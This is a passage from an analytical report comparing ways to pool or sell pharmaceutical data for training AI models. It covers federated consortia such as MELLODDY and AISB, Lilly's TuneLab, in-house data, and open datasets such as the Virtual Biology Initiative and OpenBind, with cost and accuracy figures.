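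The companies shared the first layers of the model, which turn a molecule's structure into a general description. Each company kept private final layers for its own tests, so it didn't have to tell the others what those tests measured.

Each company then compared the result with a model trained on its own data alone, and pooling improved overall results for all ten. The project reported typical gains of about 4% in sorting molecules into active and inactive, and about 2% in predicting how active they are. The models also made confident predictions for about 10% more new kinds of molecules. The gains were small for so much data, probably because each company already had millions of measurements, and extra data helps less as a collection grows.

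The gains were also uneven. Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix*, whose writer led AstraZeneca's part in MELLODDY, reports the clearest improvements in two areas: how the body absorbs, spreads, breaks down and removes a drug, and panel assays, which are standard sets of tests that many companies run. The companies gained most where their tests and molecules overlapped, since each could learn from others who had measured nearly the same thing. Apheris sells federated learning, but the explanation makes sense.

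It also suggests that Harell's first two datasets would add little to each other, since they measure such different things. A second company with T cell data would probably be a much better partner for Adaptive, but it would also likely be a competitor.

### Five companies' protein structures

The latest results come from the AI Structural Biology (AISB) consortium, a group of nine drug companies that uses Apheris' software. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank contain an approved or experimental drug, so the companies have good reason to look beyond it.

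Five of the companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) fine-tuned OpenFold3 on 20,167 of their private structures, roughly tripling the drug-related data available for training. OpenFold3 is an open reproduction of AlphaFold3, led by Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported that the companies agreed to the project before the model's official release.

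Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the training ran. Each company used 16 H100 GPUs in its own cloud account for close to a month. Each company trained its copy of the model on 80 batches between averages, then sent an update of about 2 gigabytes. The other companies had to wait for the slowest one in every round, so a 24-second delay in each of 100 rounds would add 40 minutes. The engineers also had to find a software fault that gradually filled the coordinator's memory and would eventually have stopped the run.

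Nobody could inspect all the data, and Harell's model builders will have the same problem. The companies agreed on a common format and quality rules, and each checked its own files. They also needed a common rule for choosing test structures, to keep near-copies of one company's test cases out of another's training data.

The computing was fairly cheap. Sixteen GPUs for 30 days is 11,520 GPU-hours, or about $69,000 per company at the $5.97 an hour that AWS charges for a reserved H100. Staff time, security reviews and Apheris' fees may well have cost more.

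The consortium tested the model on 1,056 private structures held out of training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the scores before and after fine-tuning, and Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data* gives the average score for public models.

| Model | Protein and drug fit together accurately | Drug within 2 ångströms of its true position |
|---|---|---|
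| OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Federated model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom. The federated model predicted about 190 more drug positions correctly than the original OpenFold3, and beat the best public model by 10 or 11 percentage points on both measures. With 1,056 test structures, chance would typically shift these percentages by only about 1.5 points, so the improvement is real. The federated model still got more than half of the drug positions wrong.

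These figures show that drug companies' private structures are very useful to a model, but not how much the companies gained by pooling them. To measure that gain, AbbVie would need to fine-tune OpenFold3 on its own structures alone and compare it with the shared model on AbbVie's own test structures. Apheris reports that the federated model beat every model trained on one company's data, but its summary gives no margin. If all the models were tested on the combined set, the single-company models were at a disadvantage, because about four fifths of the test structures could have come from other companies' projects.

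The test structures also came from the same five companies as the training structures. Škrinjar and colleagues found that models of this kind do best on cases that resemble their training data, so a sixth company with different targets should expect a smaller improvement. This matters less to the five members, who want a model that works on their own kinds of protein.

A company may not need partners to work on a single protein. Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* describes fine-tuning OpenFold3 on just ten structures of one human enzyme, which took 20 hours on one GPU and cost less than $100. The original model had placed the drug molecules badly. The fine-tuned model placed them correctly and also did better on 17 other structures of the same enzyme. This is by far the cheapest option for a company that already has a few structures of its target, while pooling should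 be more useful for targets where it has none.

The members own the model's parameters. In 2025 the consortium had no plans to release the model to anyone else, according to a Nature story excerpted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*. Four companies have since started AISB Bind, which will predict how strongly molecules bind as well as where. It has no results yet.

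Apheris runs a separate network for predicting how the body handles a drug and whether it is toxic, which it launched in February with Lundbeck, Orion Pharma, Recursion, Servier and others (Apheris, 2026). By the latest count in Apheris' *ADMET Network*, the members had trained on over 960,000 private measurements from 710 tests and beaten their in-house models. About ten times as much data closed "up to 25% of the gap". The page's summary figures don't explain which gap, and 25% is the best case, but the number fits MELLODDY's finding that much more data brings a moderate improvement.

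### Lilly TuneLab and payment in models

The drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025. It lets selected biotech companies use AI models trained on Lilly's own research data, which Lilly says cost over $1 billion to produce. In return, the companies contribute their own training data through federated learning.

This appeals to small biotechs because they could never afford to make that much data themselves, and in return they share measurements they were going to make anyway. Lilly gets information about molecules unlike its own. The biotechs also help improve the models of a much larger company that may later compete with them, though many hope to sell their drugs to a company like Lilly.

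TuneLab has also signed up the laboratory supplier GenScript and two other companies to carry out experiments, according to Huxiu's *AI制药狂奔之后，突然踩下刹车* (2026), a Chinese article about AI drug developers returning to the laboratory. This should make it easier for small companies to test the models' suggestions, but it isn't evidence that those companies' data have improved the models. A useful test would compare the accuracy of Lilly's models before and after the biotechs contributed data, using molecules from both Lilly and the biotechs.

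### Making the data in-house

Companies that can afford a laboratory may prefer not to share any data. A drug developer quoted by Huxiu complains that public results often contradict each other because laboratories use different methods, and that data anyone can download gives no company an advantage. A company with its own laboratory can choose each experiment to fill a gap in its model, look at the raw results and repeat experiments whose results look doubtful, none of which a builder on Harell's platform can do with someone else's dataset.

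The drawback is speed, because tests of what a molecule does in a living system still need people, who get through only about 300 samples a day. Recursion's automated system, by comparison, runs 2.2 million experiments a week. Huxiu also cites a June hack of the drug company Novo Nordisk as evidence that even very large companies own little data of this kind. The roughly 700,000 files involved included only about 407 megabytes of private biochemical training data. But file size is a poor measure of the data's value, since 407 megabytes would hold over 800,000 binding measurements at the 500 bytes per record assumed earlier. The hackers also may not have reached everything.

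The best-known closed model comes from Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind. In February 2026 the company reported that its new system more than doubled AlphaFold3's accuracy on a difficult test of unfamiliar proteins and molecules. AlQuraishi told Scientific American that the company must have done "something pretty novel". In the same article, Gabriele Corso, a co-creator of the open model Boltz, doubted that private data was essential to the gains.

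Corso's doubts have looked more reasonable since July 2026, when Aureka AI Research released an open model that it says predicts these structures about as accurately as Isomorphic's (*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, 2026). If an outside team could catch up within five months, better methods may have mattered more than secret data. Both models might also improve further with the drug companies' structures, since the AISB consortium's model improved so much with them.

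### The Virtual Biology Initiative

Most of the money for biological data in 2026 went to open data. In October, six organisations committed $1.8 billion to the Virtual Biology Initiative, which aims to produce data for AI models that predict how cells respond to a drug or a genetic change. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) gives the parts:

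| Contributor | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new measuring technology and $100 million for outside research |
| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurements, modelling and computing |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | New technology and datasets |
| US National Institutes of Health | Datasets that cost more than $500 million | Existing data, which Biohub will help to standardise |

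The $1.8 billion total includes past spending by the National Institutes of Health. About $1.3 billion is still to be spent, and Biohub had already pledged its $500 million in April. A good part of the money will pay for instruments and computing. Even so, the three companies' contribution alone is 20 times what Harell has raised.

The commercial funders will have exclusive access to the resulting datasets for one year, after which anyone will be able to use them (Constantin, 2026, *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push*). "We have to have some incentive for commercial players", said Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science. It is unclear when the first dataset will be released, or whether the one-year delay also applies to data that the government agencies pay for.

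AI moves quickly, so a year's head start may be worth a lot to DeepMind and Meta. The arrangement is also a fairly elegant solution to the problem Robins describes, because the companies most likely to profit from the data pay in advance to produce it, and the public gets it a year later. It can't do much for a company that has already paid for its own dataset, because the initiative mainly funds new measurements.

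More data of this kind may also add little. *Biotech's AI Revolution Will Be Won in the Lab* (2026) discusses a study by Alan DenAdel and colleagues, who trained single-cell models on subsets of a collection of 22.2 million cells. The models stopped improving once the subsets reached a fraction of the full collection. Biohub has a decent answer, since it plans to measure how cells respond to interventions and to develop new kinds of measurement, which should improve a model more than further snapshots of undisturbed cells.

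OpenBind, a consortium led from Britain, has released open data on how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. It announced its first dataset in May (University of Oxford, *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery*, 2026). OpenBind made 800 measurements in seven months, while earlier datasets of that size often took years (Labmate Online, *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery*). In August it added 717 new structures and an open model (Colbert, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, 2026). Those 717 structures are under 4% of the number of private structures the five drug companies used. At 800 a year, or even twice that, OpenBind would need more than a decade to match the companies' number, though it plans to grow into the largest open collection of its kind.

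### The four routes compared

| Route | Where the data sits | Who pays | What the data owner gets | Who may use the model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harell | Harell's closed cloud | Model builders | A percentage of the builders' payments | The builder, which can reportedly resell it | Two datasets on offer, but no published result from a model trained there |
| Federated consortia | Each owner's own computers | Mostly the members | The shared model | Usually members only | A few percent from pooling in MELLODDY; large gains from private structures in AISB, with the part due to pooling unpublished |
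| Open data | Public archives | Governments, charities and some companies | Funding to make the data, but no fee for its use | Depends on the builder, since anyone may train one | AlphaFold and OpenFold3; the Virtual Biology Initiative is still mostly a commitment of money |
| In-house data | The owner's own computers | The owner | Full control of the data and the model | The owner and anyone it licenses | Isomorphic's strong results, though the role of private data is disputed |

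Federated learning works best for several large companies that have measured similar things and all want the same model. None of them has to give its data to a cloud company, and they don't need to pay each other. But each needs engineers, GPUs and data good enough to interest the others. A startup with a clever model and no data can't easily join, and a data owner that doesn't need a model gets nothing useful.

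Harell could serve both of those companies. The startup pays for one training run, and the data owner receives cash without running any machines. Training in one place also avoids a consortium's monthly schedules and slow networks, though the owner has to trust Harell with the data. Demand may be strongest where open models are still weak. In a March 2026 Business Wire announcement, OpenFold3's makers named antibodies bound to their targets as a remaining weakness and a priority for the year. A-Alpha Bio's data measure how strongly proteins bind, not the shape they form together, but they could help a model builder with a closely related problem.

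### Whether open data makes private data worth less

Nobody will pay much for a private dataset that barely improves on what they can download, so private data loses value as open collections grow. Adaptive's *ImmSET* formula gives a rough idea of the effect. A model builder who adds data on 500 private peptides to open data on 500 others gets an AUROC about 5.6% higher. If the open collection had 5,000 peptides, adding the same 500 private ones would raise the AUROC by only about 0.7%.

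Open data can also push up the price of private data, because it produces better models to fine-tune. The five drug companies started from OpenFold3, which academic researchers had trained on public structures, and training on their own data then improved it a great deal. Drug companies even help pay for open models. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* attributes this to their wish not to depend on Google. They evidently don't expect the open models to make their private structures worthless. The effect on price probably depends on whether the public data covers the same targets as the private data or only related ones.

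Some data will also never be produced openly. Public funders have little reason to measure hundreds of failed versions of one company's antibody, and the company won't publish its own measurements while it is still developing the drug. AlQuraishi, who has spent years building open models, said in a statement published by Apheris that drug companies already have large amounts of the missing data, but that it "cannot be readily shared" because of intellectual property concerns.

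This argument applies much more strongly to some datasets than to others. The Virtual Biology Initiative will mainly measure how cells respond, so it does not directly threaten Harell's first two datasets. A public project to map T cell targets could, and Adaptive's own free coronavirus data are already a small step towards one. An owner that expects such a project has good reason to earn what it can from its data now, and to prefer a fixed licence fee to a percentage of training runs that builders may never need.
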